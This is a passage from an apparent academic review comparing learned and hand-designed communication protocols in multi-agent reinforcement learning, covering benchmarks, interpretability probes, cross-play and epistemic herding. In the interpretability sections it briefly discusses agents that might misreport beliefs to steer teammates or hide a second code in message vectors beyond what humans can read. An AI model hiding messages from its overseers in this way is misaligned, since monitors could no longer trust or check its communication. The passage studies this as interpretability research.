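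These results refute the idea that a learned protocol automatically provides an upper bound. They are weaker evidence that people design better protocols than training does, because two bits are exactly enough to name one of the hidden variable's four values, so anyone could have written a perfect code for it. The oracle's lead over the hand-designed sender was only 4.8 points in the partially coupled task and at most 0.1 points in the others, which left the learned sender almost no room to do better than the hand-designed one. Chauhan and Bera tested whether training finds a good code that people already know, but they did not test whether it can find one that people would have missed.

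The hand-designed condition was also partly learned. A script fixed the symbols, but the receiver learned from reward how to respond to them, so the comparison concerns only the content of messages. In the grid search, by contrast, people wrote every part of the protocols.

A trained reference score can be misleading, as the silent teams in the uncoupled task show. They never reached the goal because the ground vehicle learned to stand still. Chauhan and Bera then wrote a silent controller that drives to one of the sectors, and it succeeded in 24.2% of 512 episodes. Treating the trained score as the limit of what a team can do without messages would have overstated the value of the channel by about 24 percentage points.

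### Why a trained listener helps

Chauhan and Bera consider three possible reasons for the learned sender's failure in the partially coupled task. Two bits might be too few to express a useful code, training might not find such a code, or training might find one and then lose it.

To distinguish between them, they used the runs that began with a trained receiver. These runs started from the final parameters of the runs with the hand-designed sender. The part of the sender's network that chooses messages was still untrained, because a script had produced the symbols in those earlier runs.

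The head start raised mean success from 56.2% to 85.7%. Of the 25 seeds, 16 improved, 7 stayed the same and 2 got worse. The hand-designed sender was still 7.9 points ahead, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Chauhan and Bera put its upper limit at 15.5 points. The channel can therefore express a good code, and the code survives 15 million further training steps. By elimination, they attribute the lower success without the head start to the difficulty of discovering a code through joint exploration.

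Chauhan and Bera acknowledge that the new runs inherited more than a receiver. Both arms also kept the movement skills from the earlier run, and the learning algorithm kept its estimates of future reward. The new runs added 15 million training steps to the 15 million that had trained the receiver, giving them twice the training of the runs they were compared with. Chauhan and Bera accept that these advantages inflate the gain of 29.5 points, but they argue that the elimination does not depend on the size of the gain.

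They are right about the channel and about the code's survival, but the remaining explanation covers two difficulties. The agents may fail to find a code, or they may fail to learn to carry the bar well enough for a code to matter. Two further conditions would help separate these. One would start the learned sender from a silent team, which has movement skills but no trained listener, and the other would train from scratch for 30 million steps. If both stayed near 56%, the trained listener would be the likely cause of the improvement.

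Every run also used the same family of learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with the same settings. Chauhan and Bera call this the most important open point. Training time could matter too, since one of their channels rose from 38% success, which looked like a failure, to 98% by 13 million steps.

### One bit against twenty-four

The gap was even larger in an earlier comparison. Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, placed two agents and two goals on a grid. The team succeeds if the agents occupy different goals within 200 steps. Each agent knows its own position and sees objects within two cells.

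Under the learned protocol, an agent sends a single bit at each step, and training determines what the bit means. Under the other protocol, which Hill and colleagues call engineered, the agent sends a summary of its plan. A small network predicts what the agent's own policy would do over the next three steps, and a second network compresses the prediction into eight symbols, each from an alphabet of eight.

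| Grid | No communication | Learned bit | Plan summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 × 15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

Chauhan and Bera object that the plan summary and the learned message differ in size, so the learned channel may simply have been too narrow. They describe the plan summary as a continuous vector of unknown length, but Hill and colleagues specify discrete symbols. The summary uses eight symbols from an alphabet of eight, which makes 24 bits, while the learned protocol uses one bit.

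Hill and colleagues tried larger learned messages, but these did worse, perhaps because the learner had more possible codes to search. Only a single symbol with two or three possible values reliably led to more than 1% success. They also tried a version of the task in which each agent could see only its teammate's goal, so the team could not succeed without messages. The learned protocol failed there as well. A person could have solved that version by having each agent send the coordinates of its teammate's goal one bit at a time.

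People designed the structure of the network that produces the plan summary, but the summary's symbols, like the single bit, get their meaning from training on the task reward. The comparison is therefore between two learned protocols, one with much more built-in structure and a much larger message. It suggests that such structure can help a learner, but it doesn't show that a hand-written code would beat a learned one.

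The silent baseline raises a further doubt because its score of 0.0% reflects a failure of training. On the 10 × 10 grid, both agents could succeed without messages by walking the same closed loop through all 100 cells and stopping at the first goal that the other agent is not occupying. Once both agents follow the loop, this always works within 99 steps. Training failures may also explain much of the gap between 30.8% and 99.9%. Hill and colleagues trained everything on Google Colab, which has limited computing power, and report a single success rate per condition with no margin of error.

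### Where learning should have the advantage

Neither comparison gave learning much chance to do better than people. Boldt and Mortensen found a similar problem in their 2024 review. Several studies included hand-designed protocols, but mostly as points of reference and not in their strongest form. Boldt and Mortensen concluded that emergent communication had not yet surpassed the best alternative in a real-world task. Their review covers learned protocols that resemble human language, usually with discrete symbols, and leaves out most systems that exchange continuous vectors. They expect emergent communication to win in open-ended tasks that require continual adaptation because nobody can foresee every situation, such as self-driving in complex traffic.

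Shared perception between vehicles shows why a learned protocol could outperform a hand-designed one. An obvious hand-designed rule is for each car to send a list of the objects it detects. Suppose the prior probability that a pedestrian is standing at some spot is 5%, and two cars each have weak evidence that alone would raise it to 30%. If each car reports only objects it considers at least 50% likely, neither sends anything. But if their evidence is independent, combining it would raise the probability to 78%, so sending only detections discards information that would have revealed the pedestrian.

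A better hand-designed protocol would send the strength of the evidence. That is easy if the evidence is a single number, but in a camera image it is a pattern spread over thousands of pixels. Nobody can write down in advance which patterns will matter to another car with a different view. A learned encoder can compress such patterns before sending them and adjust the compression according to the receiver's errors. The grid search doesn't have this problem because an agent's whole observation fits into 17 bits.

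Designers may also choose the wrong content of messages, even in a simple task. In Chauhan and Bera's tests, codes that followed the natural rule of describing the situation as accurately as the bit limit allows lost almost half the value of communication. A learner whose code depends only on reward has no built-in preference for accurate description, so if it overcomes the discovery problem, it could find the better code that a designer who had settled on description would miss.

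Learned protocols should also have an advantage when conditions change after the design is finished. Farr and colleagues cite earlier work on mixed cooperation and competition as evidence that learned protocols can adapt to adversaries in ways that hand-designed ones cannot anticipate. Zhang and colleagues study learned protocols because they regard limited adaptability as the main weakness of engineered ones. But a learner gains this advantage only if it continues to train or has already met similar changes in training, because a network with fixed parameters cannot rewrite its protocol any more than a hand-written script can.

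How well a learned protocol compares depends heavily on which hand-designed protocol it is compared with. When two agents had to arrive in the grid search, the success rates of the three communicating protocols ranged from 38.8% to 73.4%. A learned protocol at 60% would easily beat the best-guess messages and lose to C3. In Kaman's comparison of gates, the learned gate did better on the smaller grid and worse on the larger one. In the lever game of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, by contrast, a person can write a perfect protocol, in which every agent broadcasts its number in the pool and pulls the lever that matches its rank. This covers all five levers, while CommNet's learned protocol covered 94%.

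### A fair benchmark

A benchmark for the grid search would need to put both kinds of protocol under the same limits, most obviously on the number of bits sent. C2 may send 280 bits per step, more than sixteen times what an agent needs to transmit its complete observation. At that rate, the channel hardly restricts the agents, and a comparison would mainly measure how well they use their information. Limits of one, two, four and eight bits per step would force both the designer and the learner to choose what to leave out.

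When a gate lets a sender stay silent, the silence also conveys information, so the limit per step should count it as a symbol. A sender with four symbols then has five options per step, or 2.32 bits. Researchers should also report the total number of bits sent per episode, since gates are meant to reduce it. Comparing success rates at several limits is better than dividing success by communication, because that ratio can rank a useless protocol highly if it sends very little. The efficiency measures of Farr and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues both use such a ratio.

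The silence and oracle baselines provide the range against which to judge a score. In the partially coupled robot task, for instance, the learned sender gained 6.8 of the 49 points between silence and the oracle. Each baseline needs a scripted version as well as a trained one, because training can fail on either. The silent searchers of Farr and colleagues succeeded in 40.4%, 11.7% and 1.6% of episodes, depending on how many agents had to arrive. These rates are far below the upper limits for silent teams on a grid of 2,500 cells, which are about 80%, 53% and 40%. The limits follow from the fact that four agents can make about 4,000 single-cell inspections in 200 steps, and a silent team succeeds only if each of the required agents inspects the target's cell itself.

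Evaluating learned protocols also takes many training runs. For a hand-designed protocol, 1,000 episodes measure the success rate to within about three points. For a learned protocol, 1,000 episodes with one trained team measure only that team's success rate, and another training run may produce a quite different one. Chauhan and Bera used 25 seeds and had a margin of ±12.5 points on the gap between the two senders. With five seeds and the same spread, the margin would have been about ±38 points, as large as the gap. Their estimate of the gain from a trained listener also fell from 37.2 points after 12 seeds to 27.2 after 16, before settling at 29.5.

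The right statistic depends on the purpose. An engineer who has to train a team once should look at the average run and at how often training fails. Someone who wants to know what is achievable should take the best run, test it on new episodes and check that its messages contribute to its success. Of all the training runs, the best one comes closest to an upper bound, but it still gives only a lower bound on V*(R).

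Hand-designed and learned protocols should get a similar amount of tuning. Farr and colleagues tried nine settings of C3's threshold and chose 0.20 nats because it produced little herding. When three agents were required, C3 succeeded in 69.5% of episodes at that setting and 75.5% at 0.35 nats. A learned protocol trained only for success should have to beat 75.5%.

Packet loss would test whether a protocol depends on every message arriving. It barely affected C3, whose success rate was 71.3% without loss and 71.0% at a base loss rate of 30% when two agents had to arrive and messages were not delayed. A learned protocol should be trained at the same loss rates, then also tested at rates not used in training. More messages collide when several agents transmit at once, so two protocols that send the same number of bits may deliver different numbers. The results should include both the bits sent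 and the bits delivered.

### Fixed and trained movement

Most learning methods train the agents' movements along with their messages, whereas Farr and colleagues kept movement fixed. If a fully trained team succeeded in 95% of episodes and C3 in 73%, the team's messages would not necessarily be better, because it might have learned to divide the grid into lanes. The sweep above shows that a single broadcast is enough for 100% success when agents move this way, so even a poor code for reporting the target could beat C3.

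There are two ways to make the comparison fair. The first is to train movement separately for every protocol, including silence and the hand-designed ones, with the same network and the same number of steps, as Chauhan and Bera did in their robot tasks. This would show what each protocol can achieve with movement that suits it. In the grid search, however, several protocols might then reach 100%, leaving only the time to success and the number of bits to distinguish them.

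The second is to keep the greedy movement and train only the communication. This would answer the question Farr and colleagues actually ask, but full sharing would no longer give an upper bound on performance, because the theorem assumes that agents choose the best actions for what they know, and greedy agents do not. If greedy agents share all their observations, they hold nearly the same beliefs and may all walk to the same cell. A protocol that withholds information could keep them apart and find the target more often.

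A greedy agent walks wherever fusion places the highest probability, so an algorithm that trains the fusion step also controls movement. It could teach each agent to assign the highest probability to the next cell of its lane. The team would then sweep the grid and succeed every time, even though its beliefs had little to do with the evidence. Fixing the fusion rule would limit this, but a sender could still name a distant cell to draw a teammate away from an area the sender has already searched. The message would be a useful instruction even though it misreported the sender's belief. The benchmark should therefore also measure how much probability the agents assign to the true cell, and researchers would need to find out what the learned messages mean.

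## How far a learned protocol can be read

To read a learned protocol, researchers need to find out whether a message depends on what the sender saw, whether it changes what the receiver does, what it means, and whether a separately trained team would understand it. A protocol can pass one of these tests and fail the others, so each needs a separate measurement.

### Signalling and listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish the sender's part in communication from the receiver's. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages are statistically dependent on its observations or its actions. Positive listening means that a receiver's behaviour changes because of the message it received. Formally, there must be some message m for which

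‖π(o, 0) − π(o, m)‖ > 0,

where π(o, m) is the receiver's policy when it observes o and receives m, 0 is an empty message, and the distance compares the behaviour that follows.

Lowe and colleagues concede that most agents with a channel will meet both definitions to some degree, so the important question is how strongly they meet them. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) refines the definition of listening by counting how many other messages would have changed the receiver's behaviour. For example, a receiver might have ten symbols but distinguish only an alarm from the other nine. When it hears one of those nine, only the alarm would have changed its behaviour, so it is listening in a very limited sense.

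To measure listening, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication (CIC). In a given situation, where the receiver observes o₁ and the sender o₂,

CIC = Σₘ Σₐ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))], with p(a, m) = π₁(a | o₁, m) π₂(m | o₂).

Here π₂ is the probability that the sender sends message m, and π₁ is the probability that the receiver then takes action a. The evaluator keeps the situation fixed, substitutes every possible message in turn, and records the receiver's action probabilities. The final score averages the results over many situations. Suppose the sender is equally likely to send either of two messages, and the receiver turns left with probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The CIC is then 0.37 nats. With two equally likely messages, the CIC equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the receiver's two action distributions. If the receiver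 acts the same way after every message, the CIC is 0.

A test of whether messages affect actions must hold the situation fixed. Suppose agent 1 always announces truthfully which of two actions it will take, and agent 2 chooses the best response. If the payoffs change at random every round, the best response to the same announcement will be one action in half the rounds and the other in the rest. Agent 1's messages and agent 2's actions will then be uncorrelated across rounds, even though the message can determine the action within a round.

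The CIC formula weights each message by how likely the sender is to send it. A sender that always sends the same message in a given situation therefore gets a CIC of 0 there, even if a different message would have changed the receiver's action. An evaluator can avoid this by weighting all messages equally.

### Messages that nobody uses

Lowe and colleagues show that signalling can arise without listening. They trained pairs of agents on one-round games in which both agents saw the full payoff tables, exchanged messages and then acted simultaneously. Payoffs were random in each round, and the agents' interests only partly overlapped. The games had two, four or eight actions per agent, with alphabets of four, six and ten symbols.

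The table gives the mutual information, in nats, between an agent's message and its own next action. It was at most 0.016 when agents sent random messages.

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal channel | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receivers get random symbols instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

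With a normal channel, the agents' messages correlate with their next actions, so the agents seem to announce what they are about to do. The correlation is about as strong when receivers get random symbols throughout training, in which case no message could have helped anyone. The rewards were also nearly the same, at 1.43 with the normal channel and 1.42 with random symbols in the smallest games.

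The CIC confirms that receivers mostly ignored the messages. Changing the message had practically no effect in 89.3%, 97.9% and 99.9% of games, in order of size. (The published scores for "no effect" are 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303, where the formula gives 0. These are the logarithms of the alphabet sizes, so the calculation seems to have added a constant, which does not affect the comparison.)

The correlation comes from the structure of the network. An agent's action and message are both computed from the same hidden layers, and training adjusts those layers to separate situations that require different actions. A message output connected to the last of these layers will usually produce different symbols for different actions, even if its own weights are random. That is why the correlation nearly disappears when a separate network produces the messages.

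A researcher could have compiled a dictionary of these agents' messages without noticing that the messages had no effect. Receivers had little reason to listen in these games, because they could already predict most of what the other agent was likely to do from the payoff tables. Messages can contribute more in a task like the grid search, where only one agent may have seen the target. Lowe and colleagues expect that the problem can occur wherever actions and messages share layers, as they do in many designs, but they do not claim that it is common.

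Researchers can test whether a team's messages contain useful information by training a second team without a channel, or by replacing a message with another that the sender might have sent. Both tests are safer than cutting the channel after training and seeing whether performance falls. Lowe and colleagues advise against cutting the channel because neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, so a team may do worse without its usual messages even if they contain no useful information.

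### What a successful code contains

In Chauhan and Bera's uncoupled task, an aerial robot directs a ground vehicle to one of four sectors. The messages matter, because a vehicle that has to guess rarely succeeds.

To find out what the symbols mean, Chauhan and Bera recorded 48 episodes from each of 25 trained teams. For each candidate meaning, they built the best lookup table from symbols to values and compared its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common value. The tables were more accurate by 17.6 percentage points for the goal's sector, 16.7 for the direction the vehicle had to steer, 2.1 for the distance to the goal and 1.1 for the elapsed time. They gave no significant improvement for whether the vehicle was already pointing the right way.

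Chauhan and Bera conclude that the code mixes a description of the goal with a steering instruction. That fits their theorem that the best message depends on which of the receiver's actions are better, not on everything the sender sees. But the required steering direction depends partly on the sector, so a code for one will also appear to convey the other. Comparing moments with the same sector but different steering directions would help separate the two.

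A decoder that Chauhan and Bera fitted to one team's messages predicted the sector correctly 53.5% of the time, against 44.5% for always guessing the most common sector. This is a small gain given that the team nearly always reaches the goal, but the decoder's accuracy can understate how much the messages convey. The decoder is a lookup table that assigns each symbol one fixed meaning, while the vehicle interprets each symbol using its own position and can correct its course as new symbols arrive.

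A table that matches symbols to observations can miss a working code if it ignores the order in which the symbols were sent. *Channel Randomisation Methods for Zero-Shot Communication* (Cope and Schoots, 2024) describes an experiment in which a teacher and a student see three observations in turn, and the teacher sends one of five symbols with each. Then only the teacher sees one of the observations again, and sends a final symbol from which the student must identify it. Some teachers learned to send the same three symbols in the same order in every episode, whatever the observations were, and then to repeat the symbol that had accompanied the right one. The symbols therefore meant "what we saw first" or "what we saw second", and any of them could accompany any observation. Whether agents developed this code or one with a fixed symbol for each observation depended on the activation function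 in the first layer of their network.

### Teams that cannot understand each other

Cross-play means pairing agents from separate training runs. Chauhan and Bera tested all 600 ordered pairs of their 25 teams in the uncoupled task. The success rate fell from 98.0% when a sender worked with its own partner to 14.4% when it worked with another team's receiver, which is lower than the rate for the vehicle that guesses.

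Chauhan and Bera tested whether teams had attached different labels to the same four meanings. If they had, two random labellings would agree on one symbol in four on average, giving a success rate of about 25%, and the right relabelling would restore nearly all the lost performance. A single permutation of the symbols for each pair recovered 17.3% of the loss, raising the success rate to about 29%. Using a different permutation for each of four contexts recovered 14.7%. With 95% confidence, even the best relabelling leaves at least 77% of the loss.

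Some of that recovery does not depend on meaning. When Chauhan and Bera shuffled the data as a control, which should destroy any correspondence between the two codes, the resulting relabellings still recovered 8.6% of the gap. This is probably because teams use some symbols more than others. If a sender often uses a symbol that the receiver rarely met in training, replacing it with almost any familiar symbol can help, because the vehicle then at least moves. The 95% interval for the control (3.9% to 13.7%) overlaps with the one for the single permutation (12.6% to 22.6%), so only a small part of the gap, if any, comes from mismatched labels.

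The decoders did not transfer between teams either. A decoder applied to another team's messages was right 27.1% of the time, and 41.6% after relabelling. Both figures are below the 44.5% from always naming the most common sector.

The codes evidently differ in more than their labels. Teams may categorize situations differently, or change what a symbol means during an episode. Cross-play swaps the whole agent and not just its code, so its results may also reflect receivers having learned to move in ways that suit only their own sender.

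These results are consistent with Chauhan and Bera's theorem that, under certain conditions, the best protocols differ only in their labels. The theorem allows labels to vary with context, and two of the four contexts averaged only about nine and two time steps, far too few to estimate a permutation. It also assumes a bit limit so tight that the sender must choose what to leave out, but the hand-designed sender reached 99.9% success with the same two bits.

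A dictionary for a learned protocol may be valid for only one training run. Engineers who want to monitor the protocol have to decode its messages again if they retrain the team from scratch.

### Building readability into training

Researchers have tried to make protocols readable from the start by limiting messages to discrete symbols, tying them to human language, or varying the partners that agents meet in training.

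Discrete symbols make a complete dictionary possible in principle, but Chauhan and Bera's teams produced codes that were hard to decode even with only four symbols. Most methods therefore also give symbols meanings from outside the task. An early example is *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), in which a sender alternated between playing a signalling game with images and learning the conventional names of objects. The agents still learned to communicate perfectly, and many of their symbols matched ordinary labels. In an unusually direct test of readability, people saw the symbols and had to pick the image, and their guesses correlated strongly with the right answers.

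Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, take their examples from language models. The models first play the task themselves and write messages to each other. The learning agents, which use IC3Net's design, then send vectors of 256 numbers, and training adds the loss

L = λ Σ [1 − cos(c, e)],

where c is an agent's message, e is the numerical representation of what a language model wrote in the same situation, and λ sets the weight of this term. To translate a message, Li and colleagues look up the sentence whose representation points in the most similar direction. Performance matched the best of the other methods in the simpler tasks and exceeded them in a simulated search and rescue, though with only three training runs per method.

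The translation may be incomplete. The cosine depends only on a vector's direction, so a sender can double the length of its message vector without changing the loss or the translation. The receiver gets all 256 numbers and could learn to use the length, or small deviations in direction, as a second code that a human reader never sees. The loss also does not constrain messages in situations the language models never encountered. Li and colleagues do not report a hidden code, but their method does not rule one out.

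A channel that transmits only words closes most of this gap. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues, 2025), agents have a vocabulary of 6 to 11 words, such as "Prey", "North" and "East". A hand-written program describes each observation in these words, and the agents learn to produce the same descriptions while they learn the task. Across five tasks, with seven runs per method, these agents did better than agents that developed their own continuous messages. They sent about 1.2 words on average, while the other agents sent two or four real numbers.

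The agents with readable messages performed better, but part of their advantage came from learning the descriptions rather than from exchanging messages. Agents that learned the descriptions but had no channel still did better than silent agents that had not learned them. Learning the descriptions evidently helped the networks detect what mattered in the task. The content of the protocol is also largely hand-designed, because people chose what the messages should describe and wrote the rules for describing it. A fair test of how much requiring readable messages reduces performance would give both teams the same language training and let one of them send vectors. Toquebiau and colleagues did not include that comparison.

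Their experiments also show that language grounding can fail. A competing method modelled on that of Li and colleagues pulled continuous messages towards the representations of the same descriptions. In a task where two agents had to find and occupy landmarks of the same colour, agents using this method did about as well as agents that did not communicate, while agents using ungrounded messages did almost as well as those using words.

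In Chauhan and Bera's uncoupled task, training messages to reconstruct the sender's observation lowered the success rate moderately, from 98.3% with a plain learned channel to 93.1%. Two methods that added other training objectives, one to encourage signalling and listening and the other to compress messages, also scored about 93%, so the drop may come from adding any second objective. Chauhan and Bera also report that codes which describe the state lose 47% of the value of communication. This figure comes from a small example in which silence scores 0.80, the descriptive code 0.906 and the best code 1.00, and they note that it depends on the example's parameters.

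Other recent work reports no loss of performance from making a protocol readable. Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, describe performance, efficiency and interpretability as a trilemma, and report that their method improves on earlier ones in all three. It compresses messages into discrete symbols, aligns the symbols with human concepts using text from a language model, and trains the agents to use them consistently. *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers* (2025) describes its learned language as human-understandable, and its agents saved more survivors than a baseline (0.65 against 0.34 on average, but only 0.39 against 0.32 once there was an obstacle). Beating earlier learned protocols does not rule out such a loss, since an unrestricted version of the same method might perform better still.

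Training with varied partners addresses a different problem, agents' dependence on one particular team. In the teacher-student game, there are 60 possible codes that assign a different one of five symbols to each of three observations. Ordinary training settles on one of these codes, and a student paired with a teacher from another run was right only 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Cope and Schoots then shuffled the symbols at random at the start of each training episode, so that no fixed code could work and the student had to learn the code from the teacher's demonstration. This raised success with teachers from other runs to 96%. Also replacing 30% of the teacher's symbols at random during the demonstration raised it to 98%.

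These students could also read codes from a scripted teacher that picked a new code at random each episode, so a person could presumably teach them one too. But shuffling required longer training, and replacing symbols required special training objectives that refer to the demonstrated code. The demonstration takes up three of the five steps in each episode. Teaching a separate symbol for each of the grid search's 2,500 cells would take far longer than the 200 steps available.

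A shared vocabulary also helps agents that were not trained together to cooperate. When Toquebiau and colleagues mixed agents from different runs, the agents that used words were still the most successful, although they did somewhat worse than in their original teams. Agents that did not communicate also did slightly worse, which suggests that teams develop habits of movement that agents from other runs do not share.

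### Readable messages and unpredictable teams

With a hand-designed protocol like those of Farr and colleagues, an interpreter can answer most questions before the first episode. The designer decided what each message depends on and what it means, and any team that follows the same rules will understand it. The fusion rule is also hand-written, so the interpreter can calculate exactly how a message changes a receiver's belief.

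If the receiver learns its response, readable messages don't guarantee even that much. Toquebiau and colleagues put trained agents in an empty grid and sent them messages such as "Prey North". The agents generally moved in the announced direction more often than without a message, but the effect of "Prey West" was less clear because they already tended to go west.

The value of a readable message also depends on the task. Chauhan and Bera's hand-designed symbols had known meanings in all three tasks, but they made practically no difference to the humanoids carrying a box. A reader could not have learned this from the symbols' meanings alone.

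A team's behaviour can surprise people even when they wrote every rule. The best-guess messages in the grid search are easy to read, but they did no better than silence when two agents had to reach the target. The five-cell summaries are just as readable. If an agent that has learned nothing about the target's location names five cells and gives each a probability of 1/2,500, its message is accurate, but repeated rounds of such messages can still lead the whole team to conclude that the target is in one of those cells.

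Measuring only the receiver's next action would miss this build-up. Lowe and colleagues suggest extending the CIC by sampling a few alternative messages and following the other agents' behaviour over a longer period. In a simulator, an evaluator could copy an episode at a chosen step, change one message, and run both versions to the end with the same random numbers. Comparing the agents' beliefs, their routes and the final result would show how the message affected the team. The test works equally well for hand-designed and learned protocols.

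The main advantage of hand-designed protocols is that they are easier to fix once such a test has found a problem. In the grid search, a designer can change only how receivers treat the cells a sender leaves out, then run the test again. A learned protocol may have no single part that corresponds to the fault, and retraining it from scratch can produce a different code.

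## Whether training for success removes herding or conceals it

Training changes a learned protocol only through the reward, so whether it removes herding depends on how herding affects the reward. Let s be the share of episodes in which a team succeeds, h the share in which it fails while its agents agree, and d the share in which it fails while they disagree. Then

s = 1 − h − d.

If a team earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, its expected reward is s. Moving 10 percentage points from d to h leaves the reward unchanged, while taking 15 points from d and adding 10 to h raises it.

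Herding can therefore be harmful, neutral or useful to a team in training. Harmful herding lowers the success rate, so training works against it. Neutral herding doesn't change the success rate, so how much of it a trained team has depends on chance. Useful herding comes with a habit that wins more episodes than it loses, so training strengthens it. The conjecture that training suppresses herding holds only when herding is harmful.

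### How a success reward would rank the hand-designed protocols

The results of Farr and colleagues show which protocols a success reward would favour. The table splits their episodes into s, h and d, a calculation they do not make. It uses their malignant epistemic herding (MEH) label to identify failures where the agents agreed, and it counts all failures of silent teams as disagreement. This last assumption is nearly right, since the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) of silent teams is about 0.4 nats.

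| Protocol | Agents required | Success (s) | Failed in agreement (h) | Failed in disagreement (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 2 | 40.4% | 0% | 59.6% |
| C1: best guess | 2 | 38.8% | 58.9% | 2.3% |
| C3: five cells, gated | 2 | 73.4% | 1.6% | 25.0% |
| Silence | 4 | 1.6% | 0% | 98.4% |
| C1: best guess | 4 | 38.5% | 59.4% | 2.1% |
| C3: five cells, gated | 4 | 69.8% | 5.1% | 25.1% |

When two agents must arrive, C1 teams succeed about as often as silent teams, despite herding. The difference in success is 1.6 points, with a 95% margin of ±4.3. Over all nine combinations of packet loss and delay, silent teams succeed in 39.0% of episodes and C1 teams in 38.7%. A learner choosing between the two by success rate would have no reason to prefer either, even though C1 changes nearly all the failures from disagreement to agreement.

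When all four agents must arrive, the same messages become useful. C1 succeeds 24 times as often as silence, although 96.6% of its failures count as MEH. The team still loses searches because agents head for whatever cell a teammate names, but the reward strengthens this habit because gathering is worth more than the lost searches.

C3 has more success and less MEH than C1, so the herding in C1 is a disadvantage compared with C3. Whether training removes herding therefore depends on which alternatives the learner tries. Most learning algorithms move in small steps, and the gate in C3 shows how small steps could fail. In three sets of runs with three or four agents required, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.05 nats cut MEH from about 37% of episodes to 25%, but average success also fell from 63.3% to 60.7%, a drop barely outside the margin of error. A learner that raised the threshold gradually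 would see no gain in success from this large reduction in herding, and might lower it again before reaching the thresholds at which success improves.

If training found the best joint policy for this task, there would be no herding to count, because a team that sweeps the grid in lanes never fails. But training often stops well short of the best policy. The sender that Chauhan and Bera trained on the two-armed robot task succeeded in only 56% of episodes, and the reward did not control how the rest failed.

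### Choosing a gate by its success rate

Choosing the most successful of the nine gate thresholds roughly imitates training. When three agents are required, that threshold is 0.35 nats. MEH makes up 19.0% of failures there, about twice its share at 0.20 nats, the threshold with the least MEH. As a share of all episodes, MEH is about 37% without a gate, 4.7% at 0.35 nats and 2.7% at 0.20 nats. Choosing for success alone would therefore remove most of the MEH but leave somewhat more than necessary.

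Each setting had 1,000 episodes. MEH differs by 1.9 percentage points between the last two settings, with a 95% margin of ±1.6, but that margin is too narrow because the comparison picks out two settings that stood out among nine. A second run of the sweep, which is a fairer check, gave MEH of 4.9% and 2.5% at the same two thresholds. The peak in success is less certain, since success does not differ reliably across thresholds from 0.25 to 0.40. The table gives the results of the second run, with success first and then MEH as a share of all episodes.

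| Agents required | No gate | Most successful gate | Gate with least MEH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.7%, 38.3% | 0.35 nats: 78.1%, 2.3% | 0.25 nats: 73.0%, 1.0% |
| 3 | 64.6%, 35.4% | 0.35 nats: 75.8%, 4.9% | 0.20 nats: 68.7%, 2.5% |
| 4 | 62.5%, 37.5% | 0.35 nats: 72.7%, 7.2% | 0.20 nats: 69.4%, 3.4% |

Two gates can also have the same success rate but different MEH. With four agents required, thresholds of 0.25 and 0.40 nats both gave 72.1% success, but MEH was 5.1% at one and 8.0% at the other.

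However, most of the MEH that remains under the gate is probably not herding. The label also covers teams that agreed on the right cell and ran out of time. With four agents required and a threshold of 0.35 nats, the agents' mean belief in the true cell at the end of an episode was 0.794, while 72.7% of teams succeeded. Successful teams can account for at most 0.727 of that mean, so the failed teams must account for at least 0.067. (Farr and colleagues write that belief in the true cell stays below 0.001 in failed episodes, which cannot be true here.)

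In the main runs with four agents, belief under C3 was close to all-or-nothing. Its mean was 0.727 and its standard deviation was 0.442, compared with 0.446 for a quantity with that mean that was always 0 or 1. So the 0.067 seems to come from about 6.7% of the teams at 0.35 nats knowing where the target was but arriving too late, rather than from small amounts of belief spread over many failed teams. That share is close to the 7.2% labelled MEH, and a discovery does make gated agents converge.

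Excluding these late teams lowers false agreement to about 1% of episodes or less at both thresholds, whether three or four agents must arrive. The larger threshold seems to produce more MEH because more teams find the target, some of them too late. Without a gate, excluding late teams still leaves false agreement in about 33% of episodes. In this sweep, then, choosing settings by their success rate would remove nearly all the herding that the gate can remove. By choosing 0.20 nats, Farr and colleagues may have given up six points of success mainly to reduce late discoveries.

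This supports the conjecture for one adjustable number in a protocol with hand-designed content and fusion. A learned protocol has thousands of parameters, and training could reach a high success rate in many other ways.

### What disappears from view in a learned team

These calculations require a belief from each agent, but a trained agent usually has only a hidden state, which is not a probability distribution. The distance between two hidden states does not measure disagreement either, because the vectors also encode things like each agent's position. Two agents at opposite corners can have very different vectors and the same belief about the target.

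Watching the agents move isn't enough either. *Quickest Time Herding and Detection for Optimal Social Learning* (2010) distinguishes a herd, in which all agents choose the same action, from an information cascade, in which the public belief has stopped changing. A cascade always produces a herd, but the actions of agents in a herd can still reveal information. For example, four searchers walking west may all be heading for the same cell, or each may be searching a separate lane.

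### Decoding beliefs from hidden states

Researchers can train a second network, called a decoder or probe, to estimate what an agent's hidden state implies about the target. For the grid search, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Freeze the trained team, run many episodes, and record each agent's hidden state x and the true target cell c* at every step.
2. Train the decoder to minimise −log q(c* | x), where q is a distribution over the 2,500 cells.
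3. Test it on new episodes, and compare it with decoders trained on shuffled targets.
4. In the episodes the team loses, compute the JSD between agents, the entropy of each q, and the probability that q gives to the true cell.
5. Compute the pooled belief from all the team's observations, which a simulator can do exactly, and check whether the agents are more confident than that.

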